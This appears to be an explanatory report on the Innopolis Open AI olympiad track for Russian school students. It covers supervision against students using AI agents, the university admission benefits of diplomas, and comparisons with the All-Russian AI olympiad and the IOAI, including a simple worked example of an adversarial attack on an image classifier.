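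HSE University in Moscow uses live supervision for its data-analysis olympiad, which covers a subject close to the Innopolis track's. Its *Регламент Всероссийской олимпиады школьников «Высшая проба» по профилю «Анализ данных»* (2026) sets out two remote rounds. In the first, students may not copy or share solutions, but no one watches them live. At most 45% of them go on to the second, where they show an identity document, stay in view of the camera and keep the microphone on. They may use only one screen and must not look away from their work for 15 seconds or more. HSE University bans all AI models in this round, including those running on the student's own computer and AI summaries in search engines.

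Innopolis could copy this arrangement fairly easily. Supervising a thousand students over a weekend would be expensive, but the January round will be smaller. However, a student who used an agent in November would already have taken someone else's place in January. A camera on top of the screen also doesn't show the whole room, and supervision at home is harder on students who share a room or have a poor connection.

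The organisers could instead allow AI assistants and set harder tasks. Professional data scientists use these tools, and checking an agent's work for leakage or a badly chosen metric is a real skill. But the results would then depend partly on which model a student could afford, unless the organisers gave everyone the same one. It would also be harder to tell whether a 14-year-old had learned how the methods work, because a round that an agent can complete alone is poor evidence of that. Ksenia Rumbesht, who runs corporate training at T1, said that many school students already use AI confidently in their studies, and that the summer school was meant to give them a deeper understanding.

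### What a final on campus can fix

A final on campus lets the jury check who is taking part, provide the computers and control the internet connection. The programming olympiad's *Rules of the final stage* (open.olympiads.ru) bans AI, phones, other computers, books and notes. The state's All-Russian Olympiad has also become stricter, and since 13 September 2026 contestants, jury members and organisers may not bring smartphones, computers or notes into the room, as Karina Goncharova (2026) reported in *Без смартфонов и шпаргалок*.

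Contestants in a machine-learning final need a computer with Python, its libraries and probably the documentation, and some may want to bring code they have prepared. In the 2021 final, the Innopolis jury allowed prepared libraries and internet access, but today internet access would also let finalists use AI agents. Disconnecting the network is not enough if students use their own laptops, because a language model can run offline. The safest arrangement is for the jury to provide computers with everything contestants need already installed.

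HSE University also questions its finalists about their work. Teams of three to five prepare a research project with a mentor, then present it for 10 minutes and answer the jury's questions for 15. The project counts for half of the final mark, and individual tasks count for the other half. Questioning students is a good way to find out whether they understand a model they have submitted, whoever or whatever wrote the code, but it takes a lot of the jury's time. Interviewing 60 students individually for 15 minutes each would take one panel 15 hours.

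Cheating also happens in person. Maria Agranovich's *Как и зачем изменится самая массовая и престижная в России олимпиада школьников* (2026) mentions copying and other violations at the All-Russian Olympiad. She describes the 75 points that its winners still need in the Unified State Exam as the organisers' insurance against fake contestants. Supervision is a concern at other olympiads too. At a meeting of the public council of Rosobrnadzor, Russia's education inspectorate, Artyom Voronov, a vice-rector of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, called for a common standard for the places that host finals. Participants warned that the listed olympiads could lose public trust without common rules (Учительская газета, *Рособрнадзор предложил стандартизировать правила проведения олимпиад*, 2026).

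Even if the final were perfectly supervised and all 50 cheats in the example above left without a diploma, the honest students they displaced in the remote rounds would not get another chance that season. Inviting more finalists would reduce the damage. With 120 places instead of 60, 50 cheats would leave 70 for everyone else, but the university would need twice as many beds and computers.

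## What a diploma gives its holder

Diplomas from the March 2026 final are the first AI-track diplomas that can get their holders into some Russian universities without entrance exams. The benefit depends on the university, one exam score, and whether the student is a winner or a prize-winner.

### The olympiad list and its levels

The Ministry of Science and Higher Education approves the olympiad list every year by an order agreed with the Ministry of Education, according to Учительская газета's *Минобрнауки сократило список школьных олимпиад на 2026/27 учебный год почти на треть* (2026). The olympiads on it come from the Russian Council of School Olympiads, chaired by Viktor Sadovnichy, the rector of Moscow State University.

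The list gives a level for each track, so one olympiad can have tracks at different levels. Kemerovo State University's *Перечень олимпиад школьников, результаты которых предоставляют особые права и преимущества* (2025) reproduces the 2024–25 version, which has columns for the organiser, the track, the matching school subjects or groups of degree programmes, and the level. In 2024–25, Innopolis University advertised level II for mathematics, informatics and information security and level III for robotics, but gave no level for AI.

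Level I is the highest. A track generally gets a higher level if it attracts students from more regions and its problems are harder and more original. Because the level rates the contest, a level III winner may well be stronger than a level I prize-winner, but a university that has never seen either student can only go by the level.

### When the AI track joined the list

*Приемная кампания – 2026*, a table of the listed olympiads that Siberian Federal University in Krasnoyarsk accepts, shows which seasons' Innopolis diplomas count there. Informatics, mathematics and information security diplomas count from 2021–22 onwards, and robotics diplomas from 2023–24. For AI, the table includes only 2025–26. The organisers' 2024–25 page also gives no level for the AI track, so the track almost certainly joined the list in 2025–26, five years after its first season.

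The March 2026 diplomas therefore carry the right to benefits, and earlier ones don't. Under HSE University's 2026 rules for its Nizhny Novgorod campus, a diploma counts only if the track was on the list in the year of the contest. A tenth-grader who won the AI final in March 2025 could not use that diploma to apply in 2026.

Under the same rule, the 2026 diplomas would remain valid if the track later dropped off the list. Siberian Federal University, for example, still accepts 2021–22 diplomas from a programming olympiad in the Urals, although the university's table lists no later season of that olympiad.

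The track's position for 2026–27 is less certain. The organisers announced in Время on 21 September that its diplomas would count at universities that accept level III, but the ministry had not yet published the final list. A draft in August had 79 olympiads, according to Москва 24's *Минобрнауки РФ разработало список школьных олимпиад на новый учебный год* (2026). The final list had 60, down from 83 the year before, so most of the cuts came after the draft.

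РИА Новости's *Утвержден список олимпиад для школьников на 2026/27 учебный год* (2026) mentions big data and machine learning among the remaining subjects but does not name Innopolis Open. Contestants should check the order itself before relying on a diploma from March 2027.

### Admission without exams, or 100 points

A university can give a diploma holder one of two benefits. The first is admission without entrance exams, which means the student does not compete on exam scores. The second is a full score of 100 in one subject, which the university adds to the student's exam scores in the other subjects.

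Both normally require at least 75 points in a matching subject in the Unified State Exam, which for the AI track usually means informatics. HSE University's Nizhny Novgorod rules lower this to 65 for some applicants covered by special provisions for the Ukrainian regions that Russia annexed in 2022. With the 75-point minimum, the full score adds at most 25 points, and a student with 96 in informatics gains four.

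Siberian Federal University uses both benefits for the AI track:

| Degree programmes | Winner | Prize-winner |
|---|---|---|
| Applied mathematics; computing; control in technical systems | Admission without exams | 100 points in informatics |
| Communications technology; transport radio equipment; innovation studies | Admission without exams | Admission without exams |

The programmes in the first row include those an AI contestant is most likely to want, and a prize-winner still has to compete for a place in them. A prize-winner from Innopolis Open's informatics track can enter the same university's computing programmes without exams. Informatics is therefore the better choice for a student applying there who is equally good at both subjects and likely to finish second or third.

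Universities have a lot of freedom to decide which olympiads count for which degree. HSE University's Nizhny Novgorod campus decides separately for each programme. In 2025, HSE University accepted Innopolis Open mathematics diplomas from both winners and prize-winners for degrees in mathematics and applied mathematics. The olympiad subject can be only loosely related to the degree. For example, the Moscow Power Engineering Institute's 2026 admission rules include agricultural genetics among the tracks that can lead to a degree in applied mathematics and informatics.

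A diploma stays valid for four years after the year of the contest, so Siberian Federal University's table for 2026 goes back to the 2021–22 season, whose finals took place in 2022. A March 2026 diploma would therefore be usable through the 2030 admissions.

The grade in which a student earned the diploma also matters. Siberian Federal University counts only diplomas from grades 10 and 11. The Nizhny Novgorod campus also requires one of these grades for admission without exams, but for many tracks it accepts a grade 9 diploma for the full score. The AI track is open from grade 7, so a very young winner could have a diploma that hasn't expired but gives no admission benefit, and would have to win again to get one.

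### One prize-winner, four applications

Suppose a grade 11 student received a second-degree diploma in March 2026 for a level III track, then scored 82 in informatics, 78 in mathematics and 85 in Russian, a total of 245.

She applies to Innopolis University first. Diana Vigerina of the university told Time that both winners and prize-winners may enter without entrance exams. The student's 82 in informatics is above the minimum, so it doesn't matter how many other applicants have more than 245 points.

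Next she applies to a university that accepts only level I diplomas. Hers doesn't qualify, so she competes with her 245 points plus any small bonus the university gives for individual achievements. If the last successful applicant had 260 points, she is rejected. A full score in informatics would have given her 263 points and a place.

| Where she applies | What the diploma does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
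| Innopolis University | Admission without exams | A place |
| Siberian Federal University, computing | Raises informatics from 82 to 100 | Competes with 263 points |
| Siberian Federal University, communications technology | Admission without exams | A place |
| A university that accepts only level I | Nothing | Competes with 245 points |

If she had scored 74 on the informatics exam, she would have lost both benefits everywhere and competed with 237 points, so diploma holders still need to do well on the exam.

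Innopolis University also gives all finalists, with or without a diploma, extra points in its competition for grants. Students who enrol there get a one-off payment of 50,000 to 75,000 roubles. The organisers did not say how many extra points a finalist gets or what determines the size of the payment.

The grant is probably worth more than the payment to a student who would otherwise pay tuition. Even 75,000 roubles comes to only about 1,560 a month over a four-year degree. The payments are a cheap way for the university to recruit, since they would cost at most 4.5 million roubles if all 60 finalists enrolled.

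### What may change in 2027

The ministry's draft admission rules for 2027–28 would limit admission without exams to winners, and only for results from grades 10 and 11, according to Maria Agranovich's *Ректор МГУ Виктор Садовничий* (2026). Until now, prize-winners have had this benefit too, and universities could also count results from grades 8 and 9.

This would affect most diploma holders if the AI jury, like the 2018 informatics jury, names about twice as many prize-winners as winners. It could also affect existing diplomas, because a tenth-former who became a prize-winner in March 2026 will normally apply in 2027, under the new rules. It isn't clear whether the ministry will make an exception for such students, or whether prize-winners would keep the full score in one subject. The rules were still a draft in early October.

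Competition for places is the reason for both the draft and the shorter list. If a programme has 30 state-funded places and 18 go to diploma holders, everyone else competes for 12, and a student with excellent exam results can miss out. Elena Yampolskaya, an adviser to the Russian president, blamed some of the problems in 2026 admissions on the large number of olympiad winners and prize-winners, according to Valeria Shafirko's *Список олимпиад, дававших право на приоритетное поступление в вуз, сокращен* (2026). Yampolskaya welcomed the cut and suggested that universities could in future give extra points for olympiad results.

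A student who scores 75 in informatics may now get a place without competing, while one who scores 74 gets no help from the same diploma. Giving diploma holders extra points instead, such as 10, would make the cutoff less abrupt and help both students a little. But it would also make the olympiad a much less attractive way into university, and fewer students might spend a winter preparing for it.

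### Is there a shortage of AI specialists?

The organisers say Russia's need for AI specialists is growing faster than the market can train them. They cite the 18% rise in AI-related vacancies that J'son & Partners counted in 2025.

The count supports only half of the claim, because it suggests that employers advertised more AI-related jobs but doesn't measure how many qualified people applied. If the number of good candidates also rose by 18%, the jobs were no harder to fill than before.

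Vacancies are a rough measure even of demand. A company that has to fill the same analyst job three times in a year may advertise three vacancies. Employers may also have started to mention AI in advertisements for work that has hardly changed. Better evidence of a shortage would be how many qualified people apply for each vacancy, how long employers take to fill it, and whether pay is rising faster in AI than in similar occupations.

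A student who won a diploma in grade 11 in March 2026 will finish a four-year degree in 2030, and a seventh-former who entered the current season won't finish one until 2035. Vacancies in 2025 are also a poor guide to what employers will want by then, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI.

Sixty finalists a year are too few to visibly affect a market with 200,000 vacancies, even if they all go to work in AI. Many would probably have studied computing anyway. The contest could have a larger effect through the other 800 or more entrants, if some of them discover AI this way and continue with it. To find out, the organisers would need to ask entrants about their plans before the first round and again a few years later. The olympiad is much easier to justify as a way for one university to find good applicants than as a remedy for a national shortage.

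### Does the diploma pick the right students?

Admission without exams makes sense if an olympiad finds good students whom the exam would miss. Nobody can know yet whether the AI track does this, because the first students who could use its diplomas started university in September 2026 and have not finished their first term.

When results are available, diploma holders should be compared with classmates who have similar exam scores, because holders need at least 75 points in the exam. The comparison should also include students who drop out. First-year programming marks may make the olympiad group look stronger than it is, because its members have already spent months writing Python, so results from the third or fourth year would be more convincing.

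A stricter test would compare finalists who narrowly earned a diploma with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a later difference between them would mostly be due to the diploma and the place it secured. This would show whether the benefit changes students' careers, which is a different question from whether the olympiad predicts good grades. With only 60 finalists a year, few would be near the cutoff, so the university would have to combine several seasons.

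The other concern is who gets the chance to win. Agranovich reports the objection that an olympiad is often a real chance for talented students from the regions to get into the university they dream of. This is plausible for Innopolis Open, where entry is free and students can take the qualifying rounds at home.

Entry is free, but preparation is still unequal. A student at a specialised school in Kazan may have a teacher who knows machine learning, classmates who are also competing and a short journey to the final, while a student in a distant village may have only online courses and an old laptop. The free summer school helped, but it reached at most about a tenth of the expected entrants.

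Families also pay for exam tutoring, so unequal preparation alone is not a reason to prefer the exam. It is more useful to ask whether olympiad places go to a narrower group of students than exam places do. Innopolis University could help answer this by publishing the numbers of entrants, finalists and diploma holders by region and type of school. A sharp fall in the share of rural students between registration and the final would suggest that preparation was a barrier, but would not show whether the cause was teaching, equipment or the cost of travel.

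Diplomas could predict university grades well and still go more often to students from better schools, because the teaching that helps students win also helps them in the first year of a computing degree. Admissions staff would then be right to value the diploma, and the best way to make the contest fairer would be to offer more free preparation to students who can't get it at school.

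## Larger AI olympiads compared with Innopolis Open

Students good enough for the Innopolis final can also enter other AI contests. The largest in Russia is the All-Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, which holds its final in November, when the Innopolis season is just starting. Very few students go on to the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), where Russia's team won seven gold medals in August 2026.

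### The All-Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

The sixth season of the Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence ended with an awards ceremony on 20 November 2026. The season attracted about 69,000 applications from 63 countries, up from 26 countries the year before, according to the Moskva news agency's *Двое школьников из Москвы стали призерами Всероссийской олимпиады по ИИ* (2026). The olympiad has had international status since 2025, according to HSE University's *Registration for Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2025 Now Open* (2025), and HSE staff sit on its organising committee and jury.

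The All-Russian Olympiad in AI is separate from the state's All-Russian Olympiad, which has its own AI contest, though the names are easy to confuse. The All-Russian Olympiad in AI is on the olympiad list, so its diplomas do not carry the state olympiad's legal right to admission without exams. It was at level II in 2024–25, according to www1.ru's *Winners of the All-Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), one level above the Innopolis AI track's current level.

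The field shrank quickly in 2026:

| Stage | Students | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | About 69,000 | |
| Took part in the qualifying stage | More than 36,000 | 52% |
| Reached the main stage | 3,540, from 29 countries | 10% |
| Reached the final | 60 | 1.7% |

The second figure comes from the education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, quoted by Mona Platonova (2026) in the newspaper Московская правда. Nearly half of the applicants apparently never attempted the tasks. Vedomosti's *Чернышенко: в олимпиаде по ИИ приняли участие почти 70 000 школьников* (2026) nevertheless reports that almost 70,000 school students took part. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko used the same total to calculate that fewer than one in a thousand reached the final. Among students who attempted the tasks, about one in 600 did.

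Students at vocational colleges competed for the first time. They made up 593 of the 3,540 entrants in the main stage, and school students the other 2,947, according to Uchitelskaya Gazeta's *Космические задачи и 100 баллов ЕГЭ* (2026). More than 6,600 of the applications came from colleges, so about 9% of college applicants reached the main stage, compared with about 5% of school applicants. The organisers may have used a separate cutoff for college students, or more of the school students may have registered without taking part, so the difference doesn't show that the college students were stronger.

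Reports of the final differ by one on the number of contestants. The education ministry counted 60 finalists, from 18 Russian regions and from Kazakhstan, Armenia, Belarus and Cyprus. Platonova reported 51 school students from Russia and 10 foreign students, which makes 61. The difference could be a late withdrawal or a miscount. Her two groups account for the whole field, so they include college students only if she counted them as school students, and it is unclear whether any reached the final.

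The finalists competed in two six-hour individual rounds at MEPhI, a nuclear research university in Moscow. The theme was AI for the space sector, and the crew of the International Space Station sent the contestants a message at the opening ceremony. Three Russian students became winners and eight became prize-winners. The absolute winner, an eleventh-grade student from the Penza region, received a trip to the Baikonur launch site.

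All winners and prize-winners get 100 points in the informatics exam, presumably subject to the usual minimum score.

Moscow had 14 finalists, Saint Petersburg six, and Moscow region and Tatarstan five each. These four regions supplied 30 of the roughly 50 Russian finalists, even though students anywhere could enter from home. Only two of the 60 finalists were girls, and one of them won a second-degree award.

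The olympiad has grown a lot, but it is hard to tell by how much. In 2024, more than 18,000 students from 89 Russian regions took part. In 2026 there were 69,000 applications, which suggests that the contest almost quadrupled in two years. But if the 2024 figure counts only students who attempted the tasks, it should be compared with the 36,000 who did so in 2026, which would mean participation about doubled.

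### Six tasks in Astana

The third IOAI took place in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 2–8 August 2026. AI Alliance counted 465 students from 105 countries. Other counts range from 440 students from 95 countries (Singapore's Ministry of Education, *Singapore Students Win 13 Gold Medals, 13 Silver Medals, 8 Bronze Medals*, 2026) to 473 students from 108 countries (Turkey's state research council, TÜBİTAK, *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

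The figure of 465 is probably about right. AI Alliance reported 64% more students than in 2025, and NTU Singapore's *NTU-trained high schoolers win big at International Olympiad in AI* (2025) puts that year's total at 284 contestants, which would make the new total 466. The number of countries is less certain, partly because the IOAI admits territories such as Hong Kong and Macau separately and not everyone calls them countries.

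IOAI contestants begin with an at-home round, which in 2026 ran from 1 to 15 July, according to the schedule that IOAI (2026) presented to team leaders. According to IOAI's *Call For Tasks*, written for the 2027 contest, students get three tasks at home that do not count towards the result. The first individual contest continues those tasks, and the second has new ones. A student who prepares thoroughly in July should therefore gain more in the first contest than in the second.

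Each contest in Astana lasted six hours and had three tasks. The first day's tasks covered audio, controlling robots in a virtual environment, and searching for words by meaning. On the second day, students attacked a computer vision model, wrote a program to detect text from large language models, and generated versions of the olympiad's logo.

The attack shows how much these tasks differ from predicting a column in a table. In an adversarial attack, the contestant alters an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the model gives a different answer. An invented model shows why this is possible. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero.

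Suppose a photograph of a cat has a total of 3. The attacker makes every pixel with a positive weight darker by 0.01 and every pixel with a negative weight brighter by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so 10,000 of them lower it by 5, to −2, and the model no longer classifies the photograph as a cat. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.05, a hundred times less. Real vision models are more complicated, but an attacker with access to one can still calculate which way to change each pixel.

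The IOAI's scientific committee looks for tasks with "hammer resistance", meaning that a student can't solve them with a standard method or by brute force. The tasks should also allow partial solutions, and the code should run in less than ten minutes on a T4, a fairly modest graphics card. If each training run took an hour, a student could test only a few ideas per task in the six-hour contest, and a bad first guess could ruin their result.

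AI systems could also enter, in a separate ranking. Under the conditions in IOAI's *AI Model Track*, they worked on the same six problems in two six-hour sessions, without human help and with up to 50 submissions per task. The organisers offered medals to the best systems, so they evidently expected some to do well. Results from such a track could help other juries, including Innopolis's, find out which kinds of task an unsupervised contestant could hand to an agent.

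The IOAI also had a team contest with robots from the company Galbot. All teams competed in a simulation on 3 August, and the top ten were scheduled to practise on real robots for three days before a final on 7 August. *IOAI 2026* (Safin, 2026) reports that New Zealand, Hong Kong and Brazil received the special awards.

### The Russian team and its status

Russia's eight students won seven gold medals and one bronze. Artem Gorokhov, a tenth-grader from Saint Petersburg, had the best individual result of the olympiad, ahead of students from Kazakhstan and China. AI Alliance placed Russia first among the teams, China second and Poland third.

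The IOAI (2025) regulations normally allow each country one team of up to four students. The IOAI's board decides each year whether to allow a second team, at a higher fee. Russia's eight medallists would fill two teams, so Russia won the most medals the rules allow. Countries that sent four students could win at most four medals, so the medal table is a poor way to compare countries.

The Russians' status at the IOAI has changed since the first contest in 2024. The regulations list the countries that took part that year as founders, and Russia is not among them. The list does include "team Letovo", between Romania and Singapore, where Russia would come alphabetically. Letovo is a private school in Moscow, and AI Alliance counts 2024 as the first of Russia's three victories, so this was almost certainly the Russian team under another name.

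By 2026 the team seems to have competed as Russia. Safin listed Gorokhov under Russia in the results, and Elena Marinova, the IOAI's president, opened the Russian selection camp with a video address. Under the regulations, participation is a matter of access to the contest and implies no position on the political status of any country or territory. It is unclear whether the students could also use the Russian flag.

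### How Russia chose its team

The team qualified through the Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (NEOAI), a regional contest in May 2026. IOAI rules allow countries to select students through a multinational contest if each contestant declares in advance which country they would represent. Kyrgyzstan chose its 2025 team through the same olympiad, according to The Caspian Post's *Kyrgyz Schoolboy Wins Bronze at International AI Olympiad in China*.

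Foreign students could take part online, and IOAI's *Northern Eurasian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (NEOAI) 2026* (2026) described the contest as open to anyone interested. Russians who wanted a place on the national team needed an invitation and then had to pass an online qualifier to reach the camp, which was also the Russian venue for NEOAI.

Sixty students from 23 cities came to the camp, on the campus of Sberbank's corporate university. They solved 12 problems, spent more than 30 hours in competition rounds and attended 13 lectures, according to AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad (IOAI 2026)* (2026). The organisers also advertised 140 hours of continuous work, but that would be 20 hours a day over the seven days of NEOAI, so the total must include time for sleep. The eight students the organisers chose then trained for another two months.

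An Innopolis Open result counts a little in this selection. Central University, which prepares the team with AI Alliance, sets out the scoring in *Критерии отбора команд для участия в Международной олимпиаде по искусственному интеллекту (IOAI)*. It gives up to 600 points for results at the camp, up to 100 for earlier olympiads, and up to 100 for the coaches' recommendation and a possible extra exam. Students with any points from an earlier olympiad are also invited to the selection.

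| Earlier contest | Finalist | Prize-winner | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOAI | Invitation | 10 points | 20 points |
| State All-Russian Olympiad, AI | Invitation | 10 points | 20 points |
| All-Russian Olympiad in AI | Invitation | 5 points | 10 points |
| Innopolis Open, AI track | Nothing | Invitation | 5 points |

Suppose one student at the camp won the Innopolis track and another won the state olympiad's AI contest, and neither has other results. The second student starts 15 points ahead. The first can close the gap by scoring 15 points more than the second at the camp, which is 2.5% of the marks available there. The invitation is therefore worth more than the five points, because a student without it can't earn any points at the camp.

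The period that counted for the 2026 team began in June 2025 and included the March 2026 final. The column for prize-winners lists second-degree diplomas and silver medals but not third-degree diplomas. The coaches decide how to treat students with a third-degree diploma. They can also set an extra exam if they suspect that a candidate cheated or had help with the tasks.

It isn't known whether any of the eight held an Innopolis diploma. AI Alliance credited the medallists with awards from several contests, including the All-Russian Olympiad in AI, but did not mention Innopolis Open. None of the eight came from Tatarstan.

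Central University and AI Alliance will host the Asia-Pacific AI olympiad in April 2027, and countries may use it as an official qualifier for the next IOAI, in Singapore that July.

The International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO) is a separate contest despite its similar name. The research centre IRCAI organised the 2026 edition with the Slovenian branch of the computing society ACM, and it took place in Ljubljana in February. UOI's *IAIO 2026* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives 95 participants from 24 countries, while IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026) gives 98, also from 24 countries.

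### Comparing the three contests

| | Innopolis Open, AI track (2025–26) | All-Russian Olympiad in AI (2026) | IOAI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | More than 900 | About 69,000 applications; more than 36,000 took part | No open entry; countries select their teams |
| Finalists | 60 | 60 | About 465 contestants |
| Countries | No separate count for the AI track | 63 among applicants, 5 among finalists | About 105 |
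| Format | Qualifying rounds, then a final in March | Qualifying and main stages, then two individual rounds of six hours | Two individual rounds of six hours, plus a separate team contest |
| Organiser | Innopolis University | Ministry of Education, with universities | The IOAI's board and a host organisation |
| Main reward | Admission without exams or 100 exam points at some universities | 100 points in the informatics exam | Medals |

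The numbers in the first two rows can't be used to rank the contests by size or difficulty. An application to the All-Russian olympiad may mean only that a student filled in a form, perhaps because a teacher asked the whole class to. A participant has at least attempted some tasks. A member of an IOAI team has already passed a national selection, so the roughly 465 students in Astana were selected from a much larger field that nobody has counted.

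The IOAI accepts at most eight students per country, so 105 countries could send no more than 840, however many students enter their national selections. Innopolis Open had about twice as many entrants as the IOAI, but this isn't evidence of which contest attracts more interest or has stronger students.

The share of entrants who reach the final is a poor basis for comparing the two olympiads, because entrants can include people who never open the tasks. About one in 15 entrants reached the Innopolis final, compared with one in 1,150 applicants in the All-Russian olympiad. If another 10,000 people had applied to the All-Russian olympiad without opening the tasks, its ratio would have been one in 1,317, with the same 60 students in the final. It would be fairer to start from a later stage. One in 59 students in the All-Russian main stage reached the final, and the matching figure for Innopolis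 would be the share of its second-round students who reached the final.

Following students who enter more than one contest would give an even better comparison. Nikita Pudovkin, a tenth-grader from Volgograd, won a gold medal at the IOAI in August 2026. In November, an eleventh-grader with the same name at a Moscow school, probably the same person, received a second-degree award in the All-Russian Olympiad in AI. One student's results can't show which contest is harder, but the All-Russian final was evidently strong enough that an IOAI gold medallist could miss first place. Readers could judge the strength of the Innopolis final much more easily if Innopolis University published its finalists' results in all three contests.
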